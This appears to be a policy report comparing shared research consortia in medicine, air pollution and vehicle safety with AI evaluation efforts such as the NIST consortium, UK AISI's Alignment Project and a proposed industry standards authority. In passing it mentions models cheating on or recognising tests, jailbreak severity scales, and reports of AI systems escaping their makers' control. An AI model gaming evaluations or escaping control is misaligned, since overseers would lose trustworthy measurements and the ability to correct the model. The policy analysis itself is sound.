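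A heart failure questionnaire had influenced drug reviews for years before the FDA qualified it. In lung disease, companies put results from an older, unqualified questionnaire on the labels of three drugs, although their trials had also used a qualified one. Most of the researchers who reported this worked for the drug company Genentech, which would benefit from a faster qualification programme, but they took their figures from public FDA records.

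Companies can instead ask the FDA to accept a biomarker as part of its review of one drug, which Collins and colleagues say is how most new biomarkers develop. The company doesn't have to prove that the marker works for everyone else's drugs, but another company may then have to make its own case. Friends of Cancer Research's *Modernizing the FDA Biomarker Qualification Program* explains that qualification avoids this repetition because any developer can use the marker for the approved purpose. The Duke-Margolis Institute for Health Policy's *Advancing Biomarker Utilization in Regulatory Review* (2026) looks for a middle way, in which evidence from one drug review would be easier to reuse in the next.

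An AI agency would face the same choice between accepting one developer's test for one model within weeks and taking longer to decide whether every developer could rely on it.

### A research institute that both sides could trust

The Health Effects Institute studies the health effects of air pollution. The US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and vehicle makers set it up in 1980 because each distrusted research that the other had paid for. They have generally shared the core funding about equally, so neither could cut off this money without the other noticing, or claim that the other had bought the results.

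The founders added several other safeguards. The institute's board is independent of its sponsors, and its first chairman was Archibald Cox, the former Watergate special prosecutor. One committee chooses and oversees research. A separate committee, whose members played no part in choosing the studies, reviews each final report and publishes a commentary on its strengths and weaknesses. The institute publishes both positive and negative results and does not recommend policies. Sponsors can suggest topics but cannot edit or suppress a report.

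These arrangements faced a difficult test in the late 1990s. *An association between air pollution and mortality in six U.S. cities* (1993), usually called the Harvard Six Cities study, had followed 8,111 adults for more than a decade. After the researchers allowed for smoking and other risks, people in the most polluted city, Steubenville, Ohio, were 26% more likely to die during the study than people in the least polluted, Portage, Wisconsin. A much larger study in 1995, using American Cancer Society records, found death rates 17% higher in the most polluted areas than in the cleanest. Both studies linked the higher death rates to fine particles, which are small enough to get deep into the lungs.

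In 1997 the EPA set its first limit on fine particles, relying heavily on these two studies. Companies that burned fossil fuels faced large costs and demanded the underlying data. The Harvard researchers refused to release it because they had promised to keep participants' health records private. Critics called the work "secret science", according to Harvard Magazine's *Air quality's critical impact on U.S. mortality rates*.

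The EPA, Congress and industry asked the Health Effects Institute to reanalyse the studies. It gave the job to a new team led by Daniel Krewski, a statistician at the University of Ottawa. The original researchers let the team see the confidential records. The institute's *Reanalysis of the Harvard Six Cities Study and the American Cancer Society Study* (2000) reports the work in two parts.

Krewski's team first checked a sample of the data against the original questionnaires and death certificates, then repeated the calculations. They found mistakes, including 14 deaths and 928 person-years of observation missing from the Six Cities analysis. Correcting these made little difference, and the team reproduced almost all of the original results, including the 26% figure.

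The team then tested whether the results depended on the original researchers' choices by trying other statistical models and adding possible explanations that the first studies had left out, such as local climate, income and access to health care. The link between fine particles and death held in most of these tests. But it was stronger among people with less education, and in the Cancer Society data it weakened when the team accounted for sulphur dioxide, another pollutant. The reanalysis therefore supported the original findings but did not prove that fine particles alone caused the deaths.

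The reanalysis appeared three years after the EPA set the 1997 limit, so it played no part in that decision. It made the limit easier to defend, though, because an institute partly funded by vehicle makers had found no serious error. The EPA tightened the annual limit from 15 micrograms per cubic metre to 12 in 2012 and 9 in 2024. By then the agency also had many newer studies, so the reanalysis was only part of the reason. One newer study, from the same institute, covered 68.5 million older Americans and found higher death rates even below the existing limit, which the EPA was then reviewing, according to the Renewable Natural Resources Foundation's *New U.S. Study Reports Health Effects at Air Pollution Levels Below Current Standards* (2022).

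The political argument continued even though the research was trusted. In January 2021 the EPA adopted a rule that would have given less weight to studies whose data it could not make public, and a court threw it out within weeks. In November 2025 the agency asked a court to strike down the 2024 limit.

The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis is a useful model for checking findings based on confidential AI data. Outside evaluators now report on evidence inside Anthropic and OpenAI, but if readers doubt their conclusions, there is no second team to check them. An institute with joint public and industry funding could let another group repeat the analysis under the same confidentiality rules and publish whether it got the same answer. The Health Effects Institute's reanalysis took years, so an AI version would need its staff, contracts and data agreements ready before a dispute began.

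### Automatic braking: measuring what already works

Automatic emergency braking detects an obstacle ahead and applies the brakes if the driver does not react in time. In 2016, 20 carmakers promised US officials they would make it standard on nearly all new cars by September 2022. Each company could see how its own system performed on a test track, but measuring how many real crashes the technology prevented was harder.

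Eight carmakers and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) formed the Partnership for Analytics Research in Traffic Safety (PARTS) in 2018 to study how well vehicle safety features prevent crashes. Carmakers know which safety features each vehicle has, and state governments have police reports of crashes. MITRE, which also holds the airlines' pooled flight data, combines the two, so carmakers do not have to show their records to rivals. NHTSA's *PARTS* describes the sharing as voluntary and MITRE as an independent third party.

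The partnership's second study, in January 2025, covered 98 million vehicles and 21.2 million crashes, according to CollisionWeek's *Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time* (2025). Automatic emergency braking cut rear-end crashes by about half, and by up to 52% in newer models. Systems designed to detect pedestrians, cyclists and other people outside vehicles cut frontal crashes with them by only 9%, according to MITRE's *Largest Automatic Emergency Braking Study Finds Systems Improving Over Time*.

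Pooling helps because random variation in the number of crashes can easily hide an effect as small as the 9% pedestrian result in one company's data. The analysts adjusted for some differences between drivers, but those who chose to buy safety features may still have been more careful.

PARTS's main contribution was to tell companies and the regulator how well automatic braking systems worked and where they fell short. It did not cause carmakers to adopt the systems, since they had promised to do so two years before the partnership existed. In 2021, a year before the partnership published its first study, Congress also ordered NHTSA to write a binding rule.

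Good measurements did not settle how strict the rule should be, because data on how existing braking systems perform cannot show how much better future ones could be at a reasonable price. In 2024 NHTSA required new cars to have much better systems by September 2029, able to avoid hitting a vehicle ahead at up to 62 miles per hour and to detect pedestrians at night. The carmakers' trade association sued in January 2025, the month of the second study, arguing that the requirements were impractical.

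### Vehicle radio: good research and no rule

Carmakers and the US government spent much longer on another way to prevent crashes, radio communication between cars. Ford and General Motors formed the Crash Avoidance Metrics Partnership in 1995, and other companies joined them in research that the Transportation Department helped to fund. They developed a system in which each car would broadcast its position, speed and direction ten times a second. A car could then warn its driver about another car hidden from cameras, such as one approaching an intersection from behind a building.

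In 2012 and 2013, researchers tested the radios in almost 3,000 vehicles around Ann Arbor, Michigan, and found that cars from different manufacturers could exchange messages. NHTSA estimated in 2014 that two uses of the technology, at intersections and during left turns, could prevent up to 592,000 crashes and save 1,083 lives a year if every vehicle had it. In January 2017 the agency proposed requiring the radios in new cars, but it withdrew the proposal in 2023 without issuing a final rule.

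The main problem was that a radio is useless unless other cars have one too. If a share p of all cars have the radio, and cars meet at random, the chance that both cars in an encounter have it is

p × p = p².

Radios can help only when both cars in an encounter have one, which happens 1% of the time when 10% of cars have radios and 25% of the time when half do. New cars replace roughly 6% of the US fleet each year, so a buyer in the first year of a mandate would have paid for a device that could almost never help. Automatic braking protects even the first person who buys it. Carmakers could therefore introduce braking one model at a time, but for most of them, installing radios made sense only once there was a rule.

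The rule also depended on an agency that had different priorities. The Federal Communications Commission, which controls the use of radio frequencies, reserved a band for vehicle safety in 1999. Few cars used it over the next two decades, while demand for Wi-Fi grew. In 2020 the commission gave 45 of the band's 75 megahertz to Wi-Fi and the rest to a newer vehicle technology based on mobile phone networks. The two vehicle technologies could not communicate directly with each other. Some companies, including Ford, had already switched to the newer one, and Toyota had suspended its plans to install the older one.

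NHTSA had been involved from the start, and the companies had agreed on the message that cars would send. The delay gave opponents time to organise and a competing technology time to appear. A faster decision might have succeeded, though it might also have locked carmakers into a worse technology.

Most AI safety tests are more like automatic braking, because a company that tests its model for dangerous capabilities gets a result even if its rivals test nothing. Some other proposals are more like the radio. For example, a common way for AI agents to identify themselves to one another would do little until most agents used it. A consortium working on such a project would need to know early whether an agency was willing to require it.

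### Which conditions exist for AI evaluations

Four conditions help to explain the different outcomes in medicines, air pollution and vehicles.

| | Kidney markers | Air pollution studies | Automatic braking data | Vehicle radio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defined use | Detect acute damage in rats | Decide whether the evidence could support a limit | Measure how many crashes the systems prevent | Warn drivers about cars they cannot see |
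| Agency involved from the start | Yes, with its own experiments | Yes, as joint funder of the reanalysis | Yes, as a member | Yes, but a second agency controlled the frequencies |
| Agreed measures | Mostly, after arguments over false alarms | Yes, through a check of data and methods | Yes | Yes, until a rival technology appeared |
| Formal decision | Qualification in 2008 | Limit in 1997, which the reanalysis later supported | Rule in 2024, mostly for other reasons | None |

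Only the kidney markers show shared research leading directly to an agency's decision. Four cases are too few to prove that all the conditions are necessary, and people tend to write more about consortia that succeeded.

AI evaluations are strongest on agency involvement. UK AISI and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation both test advanced models and help develop methods, much as the FDA's scientists ran their own rat experiments. But the FDA could decide whether a company's drug reached the market. The two AI bodies can advise on a model but cannot approve or refuse it, so a company has less reason to supply whatever they say is missing.

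The intended use of AI safety tests is often unclear. For example, an official cannot decide from a high score on the Virology Capabilities Test alone whether to restrict the model, ask for stronger safeguards or do nothing. The measures are also weak because scores depend on how much computing power each laboratory allows.

Neither the United States nor the United Kingdom has a formal process for a regulator to declare that developers may rely on a particular AI safety test for a stated purpose. The European Union comes closest. Its AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them using "standardised protocols and tools reflecting the state of the art". Companies can show that they comply by following an official code of practice, and can later rely on formal European standards. But the Act does not specify which tests are good enough.

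A qualification decision for AI could be as modest as the FDA's first letter about rats. A hypothetical one might read:

*Developers may use this test as evidence that a text-based model cannot complete the listed cyberattacks without human help. They must give the model at least the stated amount of computing power, and an independent laboratory must check the records for cheating. The test does not show that a model is safe to release. This decision expires after 12 months.*

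The expiry date would matter much more for an AI test than it did for the kidney markers. A rat's kidneys work the same way every year, but a new AI model may solve every problem in a test or recognise that it is being tested. If an AI agency took six years to approve a test, as the FDA did on average for outcome measures, the test would be obsolete long before officials approved it. Even the ten months that the kidney markers took might be too long for a fixed set of questions.

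One solution would be to qualify the procedure and let an independent laboratory replace the questions. Reviewers would decide once how to choose tasks, how much computing power to allow and how to check for cheating. Each new set of questions would then need only a short check that it was about as difficult as the last. Developers could not train their models on the questions in advance, although the agency would have to trust the laboratory to keep them secret.

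Agencies could try this through purchasing before they get any new legal powers. For example, a group of US agencies could accept one procedure as part of the testing that M-25-21 already requires for high-impact AI, and publish the purpose for which they accept it. A developer could then run the test once for all of them. This would cover only systems that the government buys, and some of the most dangerous capabilities have little to do with government uses such as answering questions about benefits. But officials would learn whether the procedure gives consistent results, and a regulator could use that record if a legislature later gave it the power to decide.

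## What AI consortia have delivered since 2023

A purchasing trial like that would need a shared testing procedure. The NIST AI Consortium is the obvious place to develop one, because companies, universities and government bodies have worked on AI testing there since early 2024.

### The first three years of the NIST AI Consortium

NIST (2023) called for consortium members on 2 November 2023, the day after the US government announced its AI Safety Institute at a summit in Britain. An executive order from President Biden had just directed NIST to write guidance on testing AI. NIST asked organisations to contribute experts, models, data, infrastructure or space for visiting researchers. It received more than 600 letters of interest, according to its *Artificial Intelligence Safety Institute Consortium (AISIC)*.

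The consortium launched on 8 February 2024 with more than 200 members and later grew to more than 280. At launch, NIST called it the largest collection of AI testing teams to date. MeriTalk notes that its members included Microsoft, Google and OpenAI, along with universities, nonprofits, and state and local governments.

In December 2024 the members met in person for the first time, at the University of Maryland. NIST's *U.S. AI Safety Institute Consortium Holds First Plenary Meeting* describes three pieces of work that they presented:

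- findings on a voluntary template with which organisations could report how they manage the risks of generative AI
- ideas for evaluating whether a model would help someone make chemical or biological weapons
- an assessment of how to prevent deliberate misuse of models that companies offer as an online service.

After ten months, the members had findings and plans for further work, but NIST did not report a finished test. Little more became public over the next year and a half. The Trump administration took office in January 2025 and moved away from the word "safety", and NIST had to fit the consortium to the new policy. In its AI Action Plan of July 2025, the government gave the consortium a new purpose, to build a science of measurement that would promote AI development.

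NIST had promised that the consortium's work would be "open and transparent", but FedScoop's *NIST AI consortium reemerges with new name, scope and call for members* reports that the agency had not shared records of the consortium's meetings, goals or accomplishments, which made it unclear what the group had been doing. The short summary of the December 2024 meeting is an exception.

On 29 May 2026 NIST renamed the consortium, widened its scope and invited new members. It now concentrates on AI measurement, innovation and "adoption", by which NIST means businesses and agencies using AI products, especially American ones. A safety test could increase adoption by giving buyers confidence, but it could also put them off a product. A consortium that measures its success by how much AI people use has less reason to develop tests that might put buyers off.

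It is also unclear how active the consortium has been since then. NIST described the research as "ongoing" in its official notice in May, but in July it said it expected activities to "resume in earnest" in August 2026. We could not confirm that they did.

### What the six task groups do

The reorganised consortium has six task groups. The last column of the table is an inference from each group's purpose.

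| Task group | Work | Most likely first user |
|---|---|---|
| Testing, Evaluation, Verification and Validation (TEVV) Zero Draft | Draft a standard for checking whether an AI system meets its design requirements and suits its intended use | Standards bodies |
| Annotation for AI Risks and Validity | Build a toolkit for assessing the risks and effects of AI | ARIA, NIST's own programme for testing AI |
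| AI Evaluation and Measurement Methods | Identify and rank the gaps in how people evaluate AI | Researchers and funders |
| Bias Effects and Notable Generative AI Limitations (BENGAL) | Look for remedies for misinformation, leaks of sensitive information, faulty reasoning and vulnerability to attack | US intelligence analysts |
| AI Documentation Cards | Write templates for describing datasets, models, systems and tests | Developers and their customers |
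| Chemical and Biological Security | Share new approaches to evaluating these risks | Developers and agencies that test for them |

BENGAL has the clearest route into an agency because NIST runs it with IARPA, the research agency for US intelligence, and it aims to let analysts use language models with confidence. The Evaluation and Measurement Methods group is closer to writing a challenge report. It will rank the gaps, so its list could be more useful to funders than an unranked one if NIST publishes it.

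NIST is restarting the old consortium's chemical and biological group, whose work had evidently stopped. Red-teaming and synthetic content were among the consortium's five main areas in 2024, but neither has its own group now.

### How a zero draft becomes a standard

A zero draft is a detailed first version of a standard, which NIST writes and then hands to a private standards body. Standards bodies are often slow, and many people who know about AI have never taken part in one. NIST hopes that a thorough draft will save the committee time and bring in comments from people who would not join it. NIST follows four steps:

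1. It proposes topics and asks outsiders which are most important.
2. It publishes a short paper or outline for each topic it chooses.
3. It writes a full draft and revises it in response to comments.
4. It submits the result to a standards body as a proposal for a new standard.

NIST started the project in March 2025 and chose two topics, documentation and testing. The first full draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), came out 16 months later. It gives developers templates for describing a dataset or a model. It leaves out complete AI systems, which may combine a model with filters and other software, because NIST thinks documentation practices for them are less mature.

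Comments on the draft closed on 16 September 2026. Once NIST has revised it, the draft goes to INCITS/AI, the committee that represents the United States in the main international group for AI standards, ISO/IEC JTC 1/SC 42. INCITS/AI must propose it as a new project, and SC 42 must accept it. Members from other countries can then rewrite it, and NIST expects to be "just one voice among many". If the process takes the usual two to three years, the standard is unlikely to appear before 2029.

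Even a finished standard would be voluntary. The draft uses the word "shall" for its requirements, but only a company that claims to follow the document has to meet them. A law or a purchasing contract could make them compulsory later.

The second draft, on testing, matters more for safety but is still an outline. NIST intends it as a general framework that does not focus on particular methods. Organisations will define their own requirements, so two companies could follow the same standard and set very different passing scores.

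The framework is so general partly because the science is young. NIST's *The International AI Standards Landscape* (2026) sorts possible topics by how ready they are to standardise. Terminology and some testing methods are ready. Datasets for testing, which a standard test for dangerous capabilities would depend on, need more scientific work first, and methods for explaining what happens inside a model need much more.

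### Where the results went

The consortium's known outputs are easy to list, but there is little sign of what happened to them afterwards.

| Output | Status | Known use in a company or agency |
|---|---|---|
| Findings on a template for reporting risks | Members presented them in December 2024 | None |
| Ideas for evaluating chemical and biological risks | Members presented them in December 2024, and NIST restarted the group in 2026 | None |
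| Assessment of safeguards against misuse | Members presented it in December 2024 | None |
| Advice on the zero drafts | One full draft and one outline | None, since neither is a standard yet |

The consortium's influence on the zero drafts is also hard to isolate, because the consortium is only one of four sources of advice that NIST lists. The others are emails from the public, listening sessions that outside groups organise and a working group of federal agencies.

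This is only weak evidence that nobody uses the consortium's work. A company could have improved a test after a meeting without mentioning it, and NIST publishes so little that a success might go unnoticed. But after nearly three years, the consortium's supporters cannot point to a public example of adoption comparable to that of the Virology Capabilities Test.

Like Stanford's centre, NIST could ask members every year which results they have used. Its 2026 report addresses a similar question for standards, sketching how to evaluate whether an AI standard achieves its goals, such as reducing harm and increasing public trust.

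### A government partner that keeps changing

Members of the NIST AI Consortium have had a much less stable government partner than the drug companies in the successful kidney marker project, who worked with an agency whose role stayed the same throughout. The consortium began as part of the AI Safety Institute, which became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) in June 2025. By October 2026 the center had changed its name again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), which uses President Trump's preferred term for AI.

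NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* describes the centre as industry's main point of contact in government for testing and joint research. The centre makes voluntary agreements with developers and tests their models for risks to national security, such as cyberattacks and biological weapons. It also assesses foreign models and helps industry write voluntary standards. It is also meant to guard against "burdensome" foreign regulation of American technology, which could conflict with its research if a foreign rule were based on a test it developed.

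The centre has a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of what its British counterpart gets, according to the Associated Press report *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (ABC News, 2026). In April 2026 the government hired a director and fired him within days. His successor resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been filling in. The centre also stopped publishing its reports on how safely particular AI systems performed, and in August members of Congress began asking why.

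In October the administration planned to move three of the centre's senior officials to the White House, according to Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026), which cites The Information. A White House official attributed the move to poor coordination with the Commerce Department, which houses the centre. Critics worry that political appointees could change or suppress findings that embarrass the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more money and attention.

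Both could turn out to be right. But consortium members have to trust a result before they will use it, and they can't check one that the government keeps to itself. The centre has continued to publish guidance. NIST is taking comments until 22 February 2027 on its draft advice about measuring "uplift", or how much AI adds to what people can do without it.

The centre also has the most direct path into agency practice. It has agreed to help the General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's purchasing, evaluate AI for USAi, a shared federal platform. If the centre's tests influence which models federal workers can use, that would count as adoption. The consortium is not part of the agreement, but it could supply some of the methods.

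### UK AISI's Alignment Project

The UK government instead paid researchers directly. UK AISI announced the Alignment Project in summer 2025 to fund work on alignment, which means making AI systems reliably act as people intend. In February 2026 it awarded its first grants, to 60 projects in eight countries.

The UK government's *OpenAI and Microsoft join UK's international coalition to safeguard AI development* puts the total funding available at more than £27 million. OpenAI pledged £5.6 million of this, about a fifth. Microsoft also promised support, but the announcement does not give an amount. Anthropic and Amazon's cloud computing business had already joined, so four of the Frontier Model Forum's six members now support the coalition. Other backers include the Australian and Canadian AI safety programmes, British research agencies and several philanthropic funds.

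If all the money went to the first 60 projects, they would get an average of £450,000. The real average may be lower, because a second round was due to open in summer 2026. Researchers can also get advice from UK AISI's scientists and access to computing power.

The Alignment Project solves the free-riding problem better than a membership scheme could. Public agencies and philanthropists share the cost with companies, so a developer's refusal to pay would not stop the research. It also gives academics independent funding for work they could otherwise do only inside a company. Mia Glaese, a vice-president of research at OpenAI, argued that the hardest problems need independent teams that test different assumptions.

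It is too early to judge the results. The first grants were less than ten months old in early December 2026, and a good research project can easily take longer than that to produce a paper.

The findings could reach companies in a few ways. Developers that helped pay for the research have a reason to read it, UK AISI's scientists can pass on findings when they test companies' models, and a Google DeepMind researcher sits on the advisory board. But the announcement does not commit any funder to trying a method that works. This could be a bigger obstacle than it was for the virology test. A company can run a new test on a finished model in a few days, but to use a new alignment method it may have to change how it trains the model, which is expensive and could make the product worse.

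The project could improve its chances by asking each company that funds it to name an engineer for every promising grant. The engineer would try the method on one of the company's smaller models and report whether it worked. A negative result would be useful too, because the researchers could fix the problem before the grant ended.

### Can shared research keep up?

In November 2026, METR reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* that the length of tasks AI models can complete was doubling about every 3.6 months. Task length is the time a skilled person would need, and a model counts as able to do tasks of a given length if it succeeds half the time. Most of the tasks involve software.

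If that pace continued, then after t months models could do tasks

2^(t/3.6)

times as long as they could at the start. A three-year project lasts 36 months, which is ten doublings, so the tasks would be 2^10 = 1,024 times as long.

| Activity | Length | Growth in task length during that time |
|---|---|---|
| METR's first assessment inside Anthropic | 11 weeks | 1.6 times |
| The FDA's review of the first kidney markers | 10 months | 7 times |
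| NIST's first zero draft, from the project's launch to a public draft | 16 months | 22 times |
| A typical SEMATECH assignment | 2 years | 100 times |
| A three-year research project | 3 years | 1,000 times |

The last row should not be taken literally. The best public models could complete tasks of up to 27 hours in November 2026, and 1,024 times that is almost 14 years of full-time work. Nobody knows whether the trend can last that long, or how to test it if it does. But the problem remains even if progress slows by half, since five doublings in three years would still let models do tasks 32 times as long.

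A consortium might hope to keep up by writing harder tests. Suppose the hardest tasks in a new test would take an expert L hours. Starting from 27 hours, models would complete half of those tasks after

3.6 × log₂(L/27) months.

Tasks of 100 hours would stay useful for about seven months, and tasks of 1,000 hours for about 19 months. Making the tasks ten times longer therefore gains only a year, but experts would probably need about ten times as long to write and check them, and no consortium can keep that up for long.

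A consortium can also work in short cycles of a few weeks or months, as the embedded evaluators at OpenAI and Anthropic already do, and as the Frontier Model Forum's members do when they exchange jailbreaks. Short projects can deal with the models companies are using now, and members soon find out if an idea is useless. But they leave less time for the kind of checking the kidney markers went through, and a consortium that rushed the checking could give several companies the same faulty test.

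The other option is to work on methods that stay useful as models change. Examples include statistical methods for comparing scores, ways to catch a model that cheats and a common definition of an incident. NIST's AI centre has worked on such problems. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduces draft practices for making automated test results valid and reproducible, whichever language model is being tested.

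A drawback of lasting methods is that the more general they are, the more easily a company can follow them without changing anything, as with a testing standard that lets every organisation set its own requirements. Some of the research may also be less lasting than it seems. The Alignment Project's advisers include several theoretical computer scientists, and while a mathematical proof about an AI system stays valid, its assumptions may stop being true when developers build their systems differently.

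METR's trend also exaggerates the problem for some kinds of test, because it mainly measures skill at long software tasks, while many safety tests measure behavior rather than capability. Anthropic's sycophancy tests, for example, were still relevant more than two years after publication. Researchers may also get faster as AI tools take over more of their work, so a project that used to take three years might take only one year.

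A sensible consortium would probably do both kinds of work. A permanent group could maintain the rules for running and scoring a test, while small teams replaced the tasks every few months. The consortium should avoid three-year projects that end with a fixed set of questions. SEMATECH's usual timescale of one to three years suited chipmaking but would be slow for AI.

### The companies' own standards body

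Better research will not help if nobody has to use it. Several other efforts try to pressure companies more directly, and the most ambitious comes from the developers themselves.

In July 2026 Demis Hassabis, who founded Google DeepMind, called for a US organisation to test the most powerful AI systems before public release, funded mostly by industry. On 15 September OpenAI said it was working on the idea with Anthropic and Google, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). Nine days later, The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported that the three would go ahead without government oversight and hoped to launch by early 2027. They planned to call it the Standards Authority for Frontier AI.

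*报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, by 李 on the Chinese financial news site Wallstreetcn, gives a detailed account of that report. The authority would support outside testing before a model's release, write rules for reporting incidents, set out how companies should carry out the safety promises they have already made, and certify auditors. The working group had not decided whether the authority should run tests itself. Some members thought the government's centre lacked the resources to test increasingly complex models, but nobody had settled how the authority and the centre would divide the work.

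The companies' model is FINRA, the body that regulates US stockbrokers on the industry's behalf. FINRA's power comes from the government. Federal law requires most brokerage firms to join, the Securities and Exchange Commission approves its rules, and FINRA can fine brokers or ban them from the industry. An AI authority without government oversight would lack this legal backing and could penalize companies only if they agreed to it by contract. Stan notes that, as of late September, nobody had explained what enforcement powers the authority would have.

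Supporters can reply that a private body could start within months and that its founders make many of the most capable models. The companies also wanted federal oversight at first. According to 李, the White House drafted an executive order to create a public-private regulator, but dropped the idea after Meta's Mark Zuckerberg and Nvidia's Jensen Huang opposed new controls.

Competitors have reason to be suspicious. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, accused the largest American developers of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He agrees that AI needs guardrails but objects to letting those companies write them. The authority would also decide which models are advanced enough to need testing. Meta and many developers of open models were not expected to face the first round of evaluations. The rules could therefore miss some powerful models at first and later burden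 companies that had no part in writing them.

One person who had worked with the Frontier Model Forum made the broader criticism that companies and politicians sometimes set up new organisations to answer public concern without solving the problem. The authority could prove this wrong by quickly adopting an existing method. For example, the forum's scale for rating jailbreaks would become much more useful if the authority set a deadline for fixing the worst ones.

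### The White House accord and binding law

In September 2026, after reports of AI systems escaping their makers' control, President Trump asked leading AI companies for "tremendous self-policing" under a voluntary safety pact. By 8 November the administration had not said how it would monitor compliance, according to ABC News.

A promise to the White House can still affect what companies do, because they may want to stay on good terms with a government that buys their products and can restrict their exports. More of them published risk frameworks after the Seoul summit, for example. But writing a framework is easier than following it, and a company has little reason to delay a profitable release under an accord that nobody monitors.

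Binding law is stronger because companies face penalties for ignoring it. Some places are further along with it than others.

| Route | What puts pressure on companies | Latest known position |
|---|---|---|
| NIST AI Consortium | Members' own interest | Six task groups, with one full zero draft under revision |
| Standards Authority for Frontier AI | Undecided | The founders hope to launch by early 2027 |
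| White House accord | The wish to keep the government's goodwill | Voluntary, with no public plan for monitoring |
| Binding law | Penalties and official orders | The EU has rules for the most capable models, and British MPs have listed gaps in UK law |

The EU's AI Act already requires standardised evaluations of the most capable models. California's SB 53, passed in 2025, requires large developers to publish how they take account of national and international standards and agreed industry best practices. Both laws create demand for the kind of documents that consortia write, but don't fully specify their contents.

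In Britain, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee found ten gaps in the law, in areas including independent checks on companies' safety claims, evidence of safety before release, and controls on how companies train and use models internally. Each of these would need a method. For example, someone has to decide what counts as evidence that a model is safe before an official can demand it.

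### Does a consortium supply the methods or delay the rules?

The usual argument for a consortium is that lawmakers can require a test but are poorly equipped to design one. The dispute over the jailbreak of Anthropic's model in June 2026 supports this. The export order took effect immediately, but the Frontier Model Forum's scale for judging the severity of a jailbreak wasn't available until about five months later. If such a scale had already existed, officials and the company could at least have argued about the same facts.

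The opposite worry is that research becomes a reason to wait. A company that dislikes a proposed rule can ask for the science to be settled first, and someone can always find another open question. The history of the Standards Authority offers some evidence of this. According to 李, the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to agree on standards among themselves before the government would go further, so any of the three can hold up regulation by refusing to agree. Carmakers and officials worked together on vehicle radios for more than two decades, but the government never issued the rule.

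But it would be unfair to blame consortia for the lack of American rules. The draft executive order failed because of political opposition, including from the heads of two companies that were not involved in planning the new authority. Congress was also moving slowly before the November elections. A government that does not want to regulate can find other excuses without a consortium. Rules that come too early can also do harm, because a weak test is hard to remove once companies have built their procedures around it.

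Whether a consortium helps or delays regulation probably depends on who controls the timetable. If a rule has to wait until the members agree, those who oppose it can delay it by arguing. A legislature could avoid this by setting the date itself. For example, it could require every developer of advanced models to test, from January 2028, whether those models can help with cyberattacks. Developers would use the consortium's method if the regulator had approved it by then, and the regulator's own method if not.

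The fallback would have to be somewhat stricter or less convenient than what the members were likely to produce. Otherwise, companies could do better by letting the talks fail. The regulator would also need enough staff to write its own method, which would be difficult for an agency with a budget of $10 million a year and no permanent director.
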